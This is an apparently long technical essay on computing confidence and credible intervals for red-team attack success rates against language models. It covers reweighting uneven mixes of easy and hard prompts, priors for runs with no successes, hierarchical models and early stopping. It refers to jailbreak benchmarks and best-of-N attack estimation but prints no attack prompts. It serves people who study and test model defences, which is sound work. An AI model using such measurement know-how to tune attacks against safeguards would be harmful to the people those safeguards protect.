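A run with 30 successes in 60 easy prompts and 1 in 40 hard ones gives an ordinary 95% interval of 21.9% to 40.1%. If the population of prompts is half easy and half hard, that interval is probably too high. Survey statisticians have a standard correction for lopsided samples, which changes both the centre and the width of the interval. The correction also works for red-team results if the evaluator knows the make-up of the population the result is meant to describe, but for many benchmarks nobody knows that make-up.

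### How survey statisticians came to condition

In 1969 the statistician James Durbin considered surveys whose sample size depends on chance. He thought it quite wrong to average over sizes that might have occurred but didn't, which is essentially Cox's argument about the two instruments.

D. Holt and T. M. F. Smith extended the argument in 1979 from the size of the whole sample to the number of people in each category. They argued that if a sample of 200 happens to contain 90 men, its accuracy should be judged against other samples with 90 men. Tillé quotes their view that inferences should rest on "the achieved sample configuration". They defended *post-stratification*, in which the statistician sorts the sample into categories after drawing it, calculates a result for each category, and averages the results, weighting each by the category's known share of the population.

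Tillé also shows that if an analyst subtracts the error that the mix is expected to cause, the variance over all samples falls by the variance of that error. In the population of easy and hard prompts, that would remove the 30% of the variance that comes from the mix, assuming the analyst knows how much the mix matters. In practice the analyst has to estimate this from the same run, and Tillé warns that an unstable estimate can cancel the gain. With two categories the loss of precision is small. If easy and hard prompts had the same success rate, reweighting a run of 60 and 40 would increase the standard error by only about 2%.

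### Reweighting the run

Suppose category $j$ has a share $W_j$ of the target population, and the run has $n_j$ scored attempts in it with an observed success rate of $\hat p_j$. Gelman and Carlin (2000), in *Poststratification and weighting adjustments*, give general formulas for the estimate and its standard error, which for success rates become

$$\hat p_{\text{ps}}=\sum_j W_j\,\hat p_j,\qquad \text{SE}=\sqrt{\sum_j W_j^2\,\frac{\hat p_j(1-\hat p_j)}{n_j}}.$$

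The standard error is conditional because it takes the category sizes $n_j$ as they turned out. For the run with 31 successes,

$$\hat p_{\text{ps}}=0.5(0.5)+0.5(0.025)=0.2625,$$

$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{0.25\,\frac{0.25}{60}+0.25\,\frac{0.0244}{40}}\approx0.0346.$$

The result is about 26% ± 6.8 points, or 19.5% to 33.0%, instead of 31% ± 9.1 points.

The interval's centre moves because the run had ten more easy prompts and ten fewer hard ones than a balanced run would have had. At the observed rates, this difference adds $10\times(0.5-0.025)=4.75$ successes, which reweighting removes.

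The interval also gets narrower. Excluding chance variation in the prompt mix reduces the margin from 9.1 to 7.8 points. Giving the easy prompts a weight of 50% instead of 60% reduces it further, to 6.8, because their success rate is closer to one half, where outcomes vary most.

If the true rates are 50% and 2%, exact calculation shows that the reweighted interval contains the target in 94.8% of runs with 60 easy prompts and 94.1% of runs with 40. The Wald interval contains it in 88% and 79% of those runs, respectively.

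Conditioning can change the standard error even when the sample's mix matches the population's exactly. Gelman and Carlin describe a sample of 90 men and 110 women from a population that is 45% male. Reweighting leaves the average unchanged, but if the standard deviation is 30 in the whole population and 20 within each sex, the standard error drops from 2.1 to 1.4. Likewise, 25 successes in 50 easy prompts and 1 in 50 hard ones give a 26% success rate with or without conditioning, but the margin of error is 8.6 points from the Wald formula and 7.2 from the conditional one. An evaluator who gives a statistics program the weights but not the categories will therefore get the wrong standard error.

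### A standard error that follows the mix

In more complicated samples, some common methods estimate the variance over all possible mixes instead of the variance for the mix actually drawn. Valliant's *Post Stratification and Conditional Variance Estimation* (1993) examines which methods estimate which variance in stratified two-stage samples, and includes a simulation using data from the US Current Population Survey.

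Valliant found that the usual *linearization* formula, which replaces the estimate with a straight-line approximation, does not reliably follow the conditional variance. Two methods that recalculate the estimate from parts of the sample do better. The *jackknife* leaves out one piece of the sample at a time, and *balanced repeated replication* uses a planned series of half-samples. But *The effect of multiple weighting steps on variance estimation* reports, citing Valliant's work, that both methods require recalculating the weights each time.

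The difference appears even in a run with one try per prompt, where the usual linearization formula sums each outcome's squared deviation from its category's rate and divides by the square of the total number of attempts.

| Run | Reweighted rate | Standard error, usual linearization | Standard error, conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 of 60 easy, 1 of 40 hard | 26.3% | 4.0 points | 3.5 points |
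| 20 of 40 easy, 1 of 60 hard | 25.8% | 3.3 points | 4.0 points |

The usual formula reports a larger error when a run has extra easy prompts, even though those prompts improve the estimate for the category with the noisier outcomes. Some of the intervals in Welch's example had the same defect. For the first run, the jackknife gives an error of 3.5 points with fresh weights and 4.2 with the original ones.

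This discrepancy shrinks as runs get larger. With 5,100 easy prompts out of 10,000, which is about as unusual as 60 out of 100, the two standard errors differ by less than 2%. The shift in the centre doesn't shrink relative to the width of the interval, so correcting it matters more.

Casady and Valliant's *Conditional Properties of Post-Stratified Estimators Under Normal Theory* uses the normal distribution, which approximately describes the estimated totals and category sizes in large, complex samples. When two quantities are jointly normal, the expected value of one is a straight-line function of the other. An analyst can therefore estimate the slope and subtract the effect of an uneven mix. The paper compares a regression estimator built this way with the standard ones. In the simple red-team run, the slope is the difference between the two success rates, and the correction gives $31\%-0.475\times10=26.25\%$,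 the same as post-stratification. The two methods can disagree in designs with several stages or unequal chances of selection.

### What the evaluator has to know

The population shares have to come from outside the run. If the evaluator uses the run's own shares, 60% and 40%, the formula just returns 31%. Outside shares may also be uncertain. *A comparison of variance estimators for poststratification to estimated control totals* notes that many researchers treat shares estimated from another survey as exact. If the 50% share of easy prompts came from a random sample of 200 logged requests, its standard error would be 3.5 points. Accounting for that error would widen the margin on the success rate from 6.8 to about 7.5 points.

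The evaluator should also fix the categories before seeing any results. Otherwise, in an extreme case, someone could sort the prompts into those that succeeded and those that failed. The categories would have rates of 100% and 0%, and the standard error would be zero because neither category has any variation within it. More subtly, an evaluator could group the prompts by topic, language or length, try all three, and publish the lowest rate.

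Within a category, every prompt needs the same chance of being drawn and scored. Gelman and Carlin point out that all these methods rely on this assumption, which covers missing responses as well as the original draw. Unscored attempts can easily violate it. Suppose two categories of equal size have true success rates of 50% and 2%, and a judge fails to score 30% of successes and 5% of failures. The observed rates will then average 42.4% and 1.5%. Post-stratification raises the overall estimate from 20.6% to about 22%, which recovers only a small part of the shortfall from the true rate of 26%.

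Finer categories make the assumption more plausible but leave fewer attempts in each. Gelman and Carlin's example divides US adults into 3,200 cells by sex, ethnicity, education, age and state. A red team that recorded 16 kinds of harm in ten languages would have 160 cells, which is more than the number of attempts in many runs. Categories that don't predict success only add noise. With 100 attempts spread over 20 equal categories with the same success rate, reweighting increases the variance by roughly a fifth or more. Miratrix, Sekhon and Yu (2012), in *Adjusting Treatment Effect Estimates by Post-Stratification in Randomized Experiments*, found that using many poorly chosen groups can also increase the variance in experiments.

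An evaluator who knows the shares for harm and for language, but not for their combinations, can use *raking* instead. It adjusts the weights to match one set of shares, then the other, and repeats until the weights stabilize. It can go wrong in small samples. Tillé gives a case in which raking estimates that a population contains 2.13 members of a group, although the sample included three.

### Categories with no successes or no attempts

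The formula treats a category without successes as if its rate were known to be zero. If none of the 40 hard prompts had succeeded, the estimate would be 25% ± 6.3 points, and the whole margin would come from the easy prompts. If the true rate for hard prompts were 2%, 45% of runs with 40 of them would have no successes. This does little harm at that rate because the hard prompts contribute so little variation.

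The reweighted interval is more misleading when an important category has few attempts. Suppose testers make 95 attempts on easy prompts, with 47 successes, and five on hard prompts, with none. If the two categories are weighted equally, the interval is 19.7% to 29.8%. But if the true success rate on hard prompts were 20%, all five attempts would still fail in about a third of runs. With a true rate of 50% on easy prompts, the overall rate would then be 35%, well above the interval.

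An evaluator who wants a guarantee can calculate a 97.5% Clopper–Pearson interval for each category, then average the lower and upper limits separately, weighting each category by its share of the population. Each interval misses the true rate at most 2.5% of the time, so with two categories the combined interval has at least 95% coverage, whatever mix of prompts the run drew. For the run with five hard prompts, the combined interval is wide, from about 19% to 60%, because only five attempts cover half of the population.

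An empty category is worse, since it has no observed rate to reweight. Rare kinds of harm can easily be missed this way. For example, a category that makes up 1% of the population is missing from 37% of random runs of 100 prompts. Tillé recommends leaving the empty category out and rescaling the other shares to sum to one, which in effect assumes that it has the average rate of the rest. The resulting error is at most one percentage point for a 1% category, but it could reach 50 points if half the population were missing.

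*An Exact Small Sample Theory for Post-Stratification* (Doss, Hartley and Somayajulu, 1978) develops exact results for small samples instead of relying on large-sample approximations. Tillé credits the three statisticians with an estimator that is exactly unbiased over all samples. The estimator gives each category extra weight in the samples where it appears, to make up for those where it is absent. The 1% category would have a weight of 1.58% in the 63% of runs that include it and zero in the others, which averages to the correct 1% but is wrong in every run. Tillé rejects this estimator because it makes the bias worse for the sample in hand.

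Evaluators can also merge sparse categories, using the practical rules that Little (1993) develops in *Post-Stratification*. Merging works best for categories with similar success rates, since merging the easy and hard prompts would bring back the original problem.

### Benchmarks that represent no stated population

Many benchmarks have no population shares to look up. Suppose a team writes 60 easy prompts and 40 hard ones because those are the ones they thought of. Chance didn't produce the surplus of easy prompts, so there is no sampling imbalance to correct. The 31% is the system's result on that list, and post-stratifying to equal shares would replace one arbitrary mix with another.

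*Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of language-model benchmarks, recommends building a dataset that represents the task and acknowledging the limits of datasets borrowed from elsewhere. Where that hasn't happened, the evaluator can still publish the success rate for each category. Readers can then apply their own mix. If a share $w$ of the requests that concern them is easy, the estimated rate is

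$$2.5\%+47.5\%\times w.$$

The estimated success rate is about 7% if a tenth of the requests are easy and 40% if four fifths are. This calculation is useful only if the team's easy prompts resemble the easy requests the reader has in mind, and no formula can establish that for prompts that weren't randomly sampled. It also doesn't settle whether the reader wants the rate on these exact prompts or on a wider population, a distinction NIST draws for benchmark accuracy.

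### Fixing the mix in advance

An evaluator who knows the shares before the run can avoid an uneven mix. *Survey Statistics* (2025), a statistics blog post, describes dividing the population into groups, then sampling from each in proportion to its size. Here that means drawing 50 easy prompts and 50 hard ones. The evaluator still needs the stratified standard error, because the Wald formula would make the interval too wide.

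Stratifying a run in advance gives only a small gain over post-stratification on average. In the two-category example, the typical standard error is 3.67 points for a stratified run and 3.69 for a random run reweighted afterward. Miratrix and colleagues also found that post-stratifying an experiment is nearly as efficient as grouping the subjects beforehand. The main advantage of stratifying in advance is that no category ends up empty by chance, and nobody can choose the categories after seeing the results.

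An evaluator who plans ahead can also choose to depart from the population shares. Neyman showed in 1934 that the most precise allocation gives each category attempts in proportion to its share times its standard deviation. With rates of 50% and 2%, this means 78 easy prompts and 22 hard ones, which reduces the margin after reweighting from 7.2 to 6.3 points. But 64% of such runs would include no success on a hard prompt. A safety team that worries most about rare failures may sensibly prefer a less precise allocation with more hard prompts.

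Stratifying by difficulty doesn't balance the languages, and if the judge leaves some attempts unscored, that can change the planned mix. Evaluators may therefore need to reweight even a stratified run.

### What the guidelines ask for

NIST, the US standards body, released the initial draft of NIST AI 800-2, its guidance on automated benchmarks, on January 30, 2026. NIST's announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, describes the draft as preliminary and voluntary, with one of its three parts on analysing and reporting results. Executive Gov reports that the draft recommends qualifying claims and not overgeneralising, as well as reporting confidence intervals or standard errors.

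That is sound advice, but a reader who wants to condition on the mix of easy and hard prompts needs more than an interval. An evaluator could publish "31%, 95% interval 21.9% to 40.1%" for the run with 30 easy successes and one hard one. The same line would describe a run with 25 successes in 40 easy prompts and 6 in 60 hard ones, which gives 36% ± 8.4 points after reweighting. The reader can't tell whether to lower the headline figure by five points or raise it by five.

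To find out, the reader needs the number of successes and scored attempts in each category, and the mix of categories that the result is meant to represent. The report should also list unscored attempts by category, because a total could hide that most of them came from one kind of prompt. If testers tried prompts more than once, the reader also needs the number of distinct prompts and the outcomes for each. The conditional formula above assumes independent attempts, so repeated tries call for a clustered standard error.

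Later guidance hasn't filled this gap for red teaming. *Best Practice* (2026), a guide for third-party evaluators published in July by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, builds on AI 800-2 and still links to the initial draft. It recommends checking automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample, which would help measure a judge's errors, but it explicitly excludes red-team testing and the interpretation of results. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a draft released in November, covers studies of how much AI improves people's ability to carry out tasks.

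Published papers often omit even simpler information. Ghaderi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, scored papers from 0 to 1 on how fully they described five things, including the benchmark's identity, the model's settings and the breakdown of failures. Eight papers on agent benchmarks averaged 0.38, and four on older, static benchmarks averaged 0.66. Ghaderi was the only scorer and made one pass, so the exact figures may not be reliable. Results in a low-scoring paper are harder to reanalyse, though not necessarily wrong.

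### A fuller report of the same run

The extra information takes little space. If the judge scored all 100 attempts, the one-line result could become:

> The target is the success rate for one try per prompt in a stated population that is half easy and half hard. The evaluator defined the two categories before the run, drew 100 prompts at random and tried each one once.
>
> | Category | Target share | Prompts tried | Unscored | Successes | Rate (95% Wilson interval) |
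> |---|---|---|---|---|---|
> | Easy | 50% | 60 | 0 | 30 | 50% (37.7% to 62.3%) |
> | Hard | 50% | 40 | 0 | 1 | 2.5% (0.4% to 12.9%) |
>
> The estimated success rate is 26% with the categories weighted equally, and its 95% interval is 19.5% to 33.0%, given the draw of 60 easy and 40 hard prompts. The unweighted rate is 31%. The intervals do not account for judge errors.

A reader who disagrees with the equal weights can change them, and one who cares mainly about hard prompts can see that the success rate on those prompts is very uncertain because it rests on a single success. If the judge had left ten hard prompts unscored, the table would show that too, and the reader could calculate how much the estimate would rise if all ten had been successes.

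## Do Bayesian intervals avoid the problem?

A Bayesian analyst starts with a *prior*, a probability distribution that describes what the analyst believes about the unknown quantity before seeing the data. Using Bayes' theorem, the analyst multiplies the prior probability of each candidate value by its likelihood, then rescales the results to sum to one. The resulting distribution is the *posterior*. A 95% *credible interval* contains 95% of the posterior probability, usually with 2.5% below it and 2.5% above it. Unlike a confidence interval, it gives the probability that the unknown value lies in this particular range, for anyone who accepts the prior and the model.

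Benchmark researchers already use Bayesian intervals. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) gives language models the same rank when their credible intervals overlap. This rule produced five groups of tied models on each of four mathematics competitions.

The Bayesian calculation uses all the data the model describes and doesn't average over other possible samples, so nobody has to choose an ancillary. Berger, Bernardo and Sun, in *Objective Bayesian Inference and its Relationship to Frequentism*, show this with Berger's simplified version of Welch's problem, in which each observation equals $\theta-1$ or $\theta+1$. With equal prior weight on all values of $\theta$, Bayes' theorem gives the conditional answers of 100% and 50% without anyone having to notice that the distance between the observations matters. They add that good conditioning statistics are very hard to find in complicated problems.

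### Welch's problem with a flat prior

In Welch's example, the likelihood is the same for every $\theta$ within $(1-R)/2$ of the mean $m$ and zero elsewhere. A flat prior, which treats all values alike, therefore gives a posterior spread evenly over that range. Its central 95% is

$$m\pm0.475(1-R),$$

which is exactly the conditional interval.

A prior spread evenly over an infinite line is not a real probability distribution, because its total is infinite. This doesn't affect the result here, because any flat prior over a finite stretch that includes the whole possible range gives the same posterior.

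Fraser shows that the agreement extends to every *location* problem, in which changing the unknown quantity shifts the distribution of the data without changing its shape. Let $M$ be the mean before anyone takes the measurements, and let $L(\theta)$ be the likelihood after they give a mean of $m$. For any value $\theta_0$,

$$P(M\le m\mid R,\theta_0)=\frac{\int_{\theta_0}^{\infty}L(\theta)\,d\theta}{\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}L(\theta)\,d\theta}.$$

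The left side is a long-run frequency among samples with the same distance $R$. The right side is the flat-prior probability that the unknown quantity exceeds $\theta_0$. Both are 71% when the measurements are 2.50 and 2.52 and $\theta_0=2.3$. They agree because only the gap between the mean and $\theta$ matters, so moving the data up has the same effect as moving $\theta$ down.

Success rates don't work like this, because the standard error changes with the rate. In a run of 100 attempts, raising the true success rate from 1% to 31% raises the standard error from 1 point to 4.6 points. Berger and colleagues report that exact agreement is common in models with the right kind of symmetry, but that in other models the agreement is usually only approximate and improves with more data.

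Whether a prior is flat also depends on the scale the analyst uses for the unknown rate. Spreading the probability evenly over the arcsine of $\sqrt p$, instead of over $p$ itself, gives the prior that the statistician Harold Jeffreys proposed in the 1930s. Jeffreys wanted a rule that would give the same answer on any scale. For 5 successes in 30 attempts, the prior that is flat in $p$ gives an average rate of 18.8%, and Jeffreys's prior gives 17.7%. Berger and colleagues call this difference negligible, but the two priors differ by more than a negligible amount when there are no successes.

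### No successes in 100 attempts

The usual priors for a success rate are *beta distributions*, whose density is proportional to $p^{a-1}(1-p)^{b-1}$. After $s$ successes in $n$ attempts, a Beta$(a,b)$ prior becomes

$$\text{Beta}(a+s,\ b+n-s).$$

The prior thus acts like $a$ earlier successes and $b$ earlier failures. The uniform prior is Beta$(1,1)$ and the Jeffreys prior is Beta$(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$.

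Suppose also that earlier runs on similar systems had an average success rate of 0.5%. Beta$(1,199)$ has that average and the weight of 200 attempts. Beta$(0.1,19.9)$ has the same average and the weight of only 20. If all 100 attacks in a new run fail, the four priors give these results:

| Prior | Posterior | Average rate | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Beta(1, 101) | 0.98% | 2.9% |
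| Jeffreys | Beta(0.5, 100.5) | 0.50% | 1.9% |
| Earlier runs, weight 200 | Beta(1, 299) | 0.33% | 1.0% |
| Earlier runs, weight 20 | Beta(0.1, 119.9) | 0.08% | 0.5% |

The highest limit is six times the lowest. The uniform prior's limit is nearly equal to the rule of three's. In *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*, Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009) found that, among the common default priors, only the uniform prior and one proposed by Zellner agree with the rule.

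Oddly, the prior with less weight, Beta$(0.1,19.9)$, gives the smaller limit, because it puts 56% of its probability on rates below 0.01%, while Beta$(1,199)$, which has the same mean, puts 2% there. To choose a prior, an evaluator therefore needs to know how much the rates in earlier runs varied as well as their average.

The prior has so much influence because a run with no successes barely distinguishes between very low rates. All of 100 attempts would fail 99% of the time if the true success rate were 0.01%, and 90% of the time if it were 0.1%. Kaur calculates that even the 313 prompts of StrongREJECT, a jailbreak benchmark, would produce no successes 73% of the time at a true rate of 0.1%. The prior matters much less with 20 successes in 100 attempts, where the uniform and Jeffreys priors give upper limits of 27.5% and 27.2%.

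A strong prior can still mislead when successes are common. If 20 of the 100 attacks succeeded, a Beta$(1,199)$ prior would give a posterior mean of 7%, because the earlier runs would count for twice as much as the new one. An evaluator could then miss that a new system is far more vulnerable than its predecessors.

Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, argue for using earlier evidence. The uniform and Jeffreys priors both give even odds that the rate is above 50%, which is absurd for most rare events. Their example is a new X-ray contrast agent, given to 167 patients without a serious reaction. The old agent caused serious reactions in 0.15% of patients. Winkler and colleagues chose a prior with that mean and a 95% chance that the new risk was below 0.75%, and obtained a 95% upper limit of 0.11%, compared with 1.8% from the rule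 of three.

The 167 patients contributed little to that limit. The prior already gave a probability of about 88% that the risk was below 0.11%. If the new agent were exactly as risky as the old one, 167 patients would have no reactions 78% of the time.

Ergun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Bayesian Methods for Uncertainty Quantification in Sparse AI Evaluation*, used such a prior, a weak beta distribution chosen from public evaluation results, and updated it with at most 31 outcomes from a new benchmark. In a forecasting competition, this reduced the error score by 24.6% compared with always predicting 50%. Always predicting 50% is a weak baseline, and a test of forecasts doesn't establish that the model's intervals have the right coverage.

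### Gelman's warning

In a 2014 blog post about the paper by Morey and colleagues, the statistician Andrew Gelman warned against treating every confidence interval as a credible interval, even though a flat prior sometimes makes the two match. He invented a medical study of a small effect that estimates an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a disease in two groups, at 3.0, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.1 to 8.2. Gelman had no objection to this as a confidence interval, but reading it as a posterior implies that an odds ratio near 8.2 is a serious possibility, although real odds ratios are much more often near 1.1.

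A more realistic prior changes the answer considerably. One such prior assumes that 95% of true odds ratios in this field are between about 0.4 and 2.7, centred on 1 on a logarithmic scale. The estimate then falls to 1.7 and the interval becomes 0.85 to 3.4, which includes an odds ratio of 1, meaning no effect.

Using a uniform prior for a red-team run with no successes assumes that, before the run, there was a 90% chance that the success rate was above 10%. For a well-defended system, this overstates the risk. After 100 failed attacks, the uniform prior gives a 36% probability that the rate is above 1%, while a Beta$(1,199)$ prior, which favors low rates, gives only 5%.

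### An interval can condition only on what the model contains

A credible interval doesn't automatically allow for an uneven mix of prompts. For the run with 31 successes in 100 attempts, drawn from a population that is half easy and half hard, a uniform prior on the overall rate gives an interval of about 23% to 41%. The interval is the same whether the run had 60 easy prompts or 40, because the model includes only the numbers of successes and attempts.

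This Bayesian interval includes the 26% target for the same counts as the Wilson interval, so its coverage also falls to 82.4% in runs with 60 easy prompts.

Adding the categories to the model removes most of the problem. With a separate uniform prior for each category's rate and equal weights, 30 successes in 60 easy prompts and 1 in 40 hard ones give an interval of about 20.6% to 34.5%, compared with 19.5% to 33.0% from post-stratification. The Bayesian interval is slightly higher because the uniform prior raises the estimate for hard prompts from 2.5% to 4.8%.

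A *hierarchical model* replaces these separate priors with a common distribution that the analyst estimates from the run. Each category or prompt $j$ has its own rate $\theta_j$, drawn from a shared Beta$(\alpha,\beta)$. Given $\alpha$ and $\beta$, the estimate for a category with $s_j$ successes in $n_j$ attempts is

$$\frac{\alpha+s_j}{\alpha+\beta+n_j}.$$

If the shared distribution is Beta$(2,8)$, a category with no successes in 5 attempts has an estimated rate of 13%, and one with no successes in 100 has an estimated rate of 1.8%. Post-stratification would estimate both rates as zero. As a category's number of attempts grows, the model's estimate moves from the overall average of 20% toward the category's observed rate.

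*Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) similarly uses a prior with the weight of 4,000 questions to stabilize the estimates for small tasks. In its example, the prior leads to the correct conclusion about which of two models is better.

The same averaging can hide a dangerous category. Three successes in 5 attempts would give an estimate of 33% instead of 60%. That is sensible if the category resembles the others, but the estimate will be too low if the defences there really are weak.

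When testers try each prompt several times, a hierarchical model also accounts for the correlation between tries of the same prompt, which equals $1/(\alpha+\beta+1)$. The model need not be Bayesian. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) fits such models by maximum likelihood and derives approximate confidence intervals from them.

The shape of the shared distribution is also an assumption. Under a beta distribution, every prompt has some chance of success, so every prompt breaks with enough tries. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) notes that filters may make some prompts unbreakable, and adds a share $\pi$ of prompts whose success rate is exactly zero. The proportion of prompts broken then levels off at $1-\pi$ as the number of tries grows.

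### The clustered-question simulation

Bowyer and colleagues tested a hierarchical model on simulated benchmarks in which several questions belong to one task, such as questions about the same passage. They generated the data in four steps:

$$d\sim\text{Gamma}(1,1),\qquad \theta\sim\text{Beta}(1,1),$$
$$\theta_t\sim\text{Beta}\big(d\theta,\ d(1-\theta)\big),\qquad y_{i,t}\sim\text{Bernoulli}(\theta_t).$$

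Here $\theta$ is the overall success rate, which the intervals are supposed to contain, $\theta_t$ is the rate on task $t$, and $y_{i,t}$ is the outcome of question $i$ in that task. $d$ controls how much the tasks differ. When $d$ is small, most tasks are either very easy or very hard.

To compute the Bayesian interval, they drew 10,000 pairs of $\theta$ and $d$ from the prior and weighted each pair by how well it explained the number of successes in every task. They then resampled the values of $\theta$ by weight and took the middle 95%. They compared this method with normal-approximation and bootstrap intervals, each with and without an allowance for clusters. They also compared it with Wilson, Clopper–Pearson and simple Bayesian intervals, all calculated as if the questions were independent.

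Only the Bayesian method with the clustered model had the intended coverage at every sample size. Even the normal approximation with clustered standard errors had too little coverage in small samples. The simple Bayesian interval also lacked the intended coverage at some sample sizes, which confirms that the model mattered, not just the use of a prior.

But the winning method assumed the very model and priors that had generated the data. Under those conditions its average coverage has to be right. If $I(X)$ is the credible interval for data $X$, then

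$$P\{\theta\in I(X)\}=E\big[P\{\theta\in I(X)\mid X\}\big]=0.95.$$

The result confirms that the computation works and that the other methods fail on such data, but it can't establish that real benchmarks resemble the model.

Bowyer and colleagues partly addressed this by using the same alternative rates for $\theta$ as in their tests with independent questions. The clustered Bayesian intervals still came close to the intended coverage. However, the task rates always followed the same beta model, with $d$ drawn from the same distribution.

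That distribution makes results within a task unusually correlated. The correlation is $1/(d+1)$, and it exceeds one half in about 63% of the simulated datasets. Miller's standard errors for MGSM, a multilingual mathematics benchmark, imply a correlation of about 0.28, and only about 8% of the simulated datasets have one that low. The simulations also included no prompts that can never succeed, and they did not focus on overall success rates below 1%, which red teams often encounter.

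### Coverage at a particular true rate

A frequentist can object that a credible interval's 95% depends on the prior and may not hold for the system under test. In an extreme case, the interval is equal-tailed and comes from a uniform prior. If all 100 attempts fail, it runs from 0.025% to 3.6%, and any successes would move it higher. If the true success rate is 0.01%, the interval never contains it, so coverage is zero.

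The Jeffreys prior has the same problem, which Brown and colleagues avoid by setting the lower limit to zero whenever there are no successes. The adjusted interval's coverage is very close to 95% when averaged over all rates, but it drops sharply at some low rates. For example, coverage is 88% with 100 attempts and a true rate of 2.5%.

A prior based on earlier runs can do worse. With Beta$(1,199)$, the 95% upper limit falls below a true rate of 2% in about 40% of runs. Under that prior, fewer than 2% of systems have a rate that high, so these errors hardly affect the average over all systems, but they matter a great deal to someone testing one of those systems.

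Bayesians can reply that any statement about how probable a target is, given one run, needs a prior, and that it is better to state the prior openly. Morey and colleagues say that readers should interpret a credible interval in light of its prior. They add that no choice of prior would produce the other intervals for the lost submersible. A reader who doubts a published prior can replace it and recalculate.

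Winkler and colleagues add that an upper limit that looks cautious can mislead. One of them, Smith, had a newborn daughter who tested positive for a rare metabolic disorder, on a test that had previously given about 13,000 correct negative results. Using the rule-of-three limit as the test's false-positive rate puts her chance of having the disorder below 2%, whereas using their posterior mean puts it at 5.3%. Similarly, an evaluator who assumes the highest plausible false-alarm rate for a judge will underestimate how often attacks succeed.

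Bayesians and frequentists can agree to use coverage as a test of the prior. Berger and colleagues doubt that any prior is truly objective and recommend conventional ones that perform well in repeated sampling. Bowyer and colleagues likewise judge credible intervals by simulated coverage, while acknowledging that credible and confidence intervals mean different things.

A red team can run the same check before an evaluation by choosing true rates that matter for the decision, such as 0.1%, 1% and 5%, simulating many runs at each, and counting how often the credible interval contains the true rate. Some simulations should break the model's assumptions, for example by including unbreakable prompts. The team should also count separately for runs with different mixes of prompts, because an interval that ignores the mix can contain the true rate often enough overall but too rarely in runs with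 an unbalanced mix.

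## What if the attackers searched, stopped early or reported their best attack?

Red teams rarely follow a fixed plan. Testers drop attacks that keep failing, refine ones that nearly work, stop once they break the system, and report their most successful attack. The number of attempts and the choice of attack then depend on the outcomes, so neither is ancillary, whereas the number of attempts was ancillary when the budget alone decided it. An analyst who treats the number and the choice as fixed can get an interval with the wrong width or coverage.

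### Stopping at the first success

Suppose a tester repeats an attack until it works, and it works on attempt 20. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, an analyst could treat this as one success in a fixed run of 20. The exact Clopper–Pearson interval is then 0.13% to 24.9%.

But the tester planned to stop at the first success, not after 20 attempts. The number of attempts, $N$, is therefore the only result that gives information about the success rate, $p$. It averages $1/p$, which is 5 at a success rate of 20% and 50 at a rate of 2%. An exact 95% interval that accounts for the stopping rule runs from 0.13% to 17.6%.

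The lower ends agree because the first success comes by attempt 20 exactly when 20 attempts would include at least one success. The upper ends differ because the two plans have different sets of results that count as "this few successes or fewer". In a fixed run those results are zero or one success, and their probability is

$$(1-p)^{20}+20p(1-p)^{19}.$$

In the stopped run, the equivalent is needing at least 20 attempts, which means the first 19 fail. The probability of this is $(1-p)^{19}$. If the success rate is 20%, the two probabilities are 6.9% and 1.4%. Only the second is below the method's 2.5% cutoff, so 20% is inside the first interval but outside the second.

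Conditioning on $N$ can't help here because it leaves nothing to vary. Every run that stops at attempt 20 has exactly one success.

Ignoring the stopping rule only makes the Clopper–Pearson interval too wide, but it can push the Wilson interval's coverage well below 95%. When the first attempt succeeds and ends the run, the Wilson interval is 20.7% to 100%. If the true rate is 20%, the interval misses it in the one run in five that ends this way, and overall coverage is 79.5%. The observed rate is also biased upward. At a true rate of 10%, it averages about 26%, because a success on the first attempt gives an observed rate of 100%.

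Many evaluations stop early on each prompt separately. In *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026), the attacker tries each prompt until it succeeds or has made five attempts. The main result is the share of prompts broken within five attempts. Stopping early doesn't distort that share, because each prompt counts once and more attempts after a success couldn't change its result. The one-attempt and three-attempt rates come from the same records.

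Dividing successes by attempts instead can understate the single-try rate. In the population of easy and hard prompts, that rate is 26%, and the attacker breaks 53% of prompts within five tries if repeated tries are independent. Successes divided by attempts would be about 16%, because the hard prompts use up most of the attempts.

### The likelihood principle

For the run that ended on attempt 20, the likelihood of a candidate rate $p$ is

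$$20p(1-p)^{19}\ \text{ under the fixed plan},\qquad p(1-p)^{19}\ \text{ under the stopping rule}.$$

The factor of 20 counts the places where the single success could have fallen. It doesn't depend on $p$, so the relative support for any two candidate rates is the same under both plans. Under the *likelihood principle*, the likelihood contains all the evidence that data provide about an unknown quantity, and constant factors don't matter. Anyone who accepts this must treat the two runs as equivalent, although their 95% confidence intervals differ.

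A Bayesian analysis gives this equivalence automatically if its prior doesn't depend on the sampling plan, because the constant cancels when the posterior is rescaled. With a uniform prior, the 95% credible interval is 1.2% to 23.8% under either plan. Jeffreys's rule, however, derives the prior from the sampling plan, so the posterior mean here is 7.1% for the fixed plan and 4.9% for the stopping rule.

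Frequentists object that an evaluator who chooses when to stop can also choose a convenient result. Suppose an evaluator computes an ordinary 95% interval after every 100 attempts, up to 1,000. Each of the ten intervals has about 95% coverage on its own, but by the normal approximation there is a 19% chance that at least one misses the true rate. The evaluator could stop at that interval and publish it. The likelihood would be the same as if the evaluator had planned to stop there.

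Bayesians and frequentists want different guarantees. If the prior is correct, a credible interval's average coverage holds under any stopping rule, but its coverage at one particular true rate, which frequentists want, may not. In 1962 Allan Birnbaum made it harder to choose between the two. He argued that the likelihood principle follows from two ideas many frequentists accept: that only a sufficient statistic matters, and that one should condition on which experiment was performed, as in Cox's example of the two instruments. By 1970 he had rejected the principle because he couldn't reconcile it with the idea of confidence.

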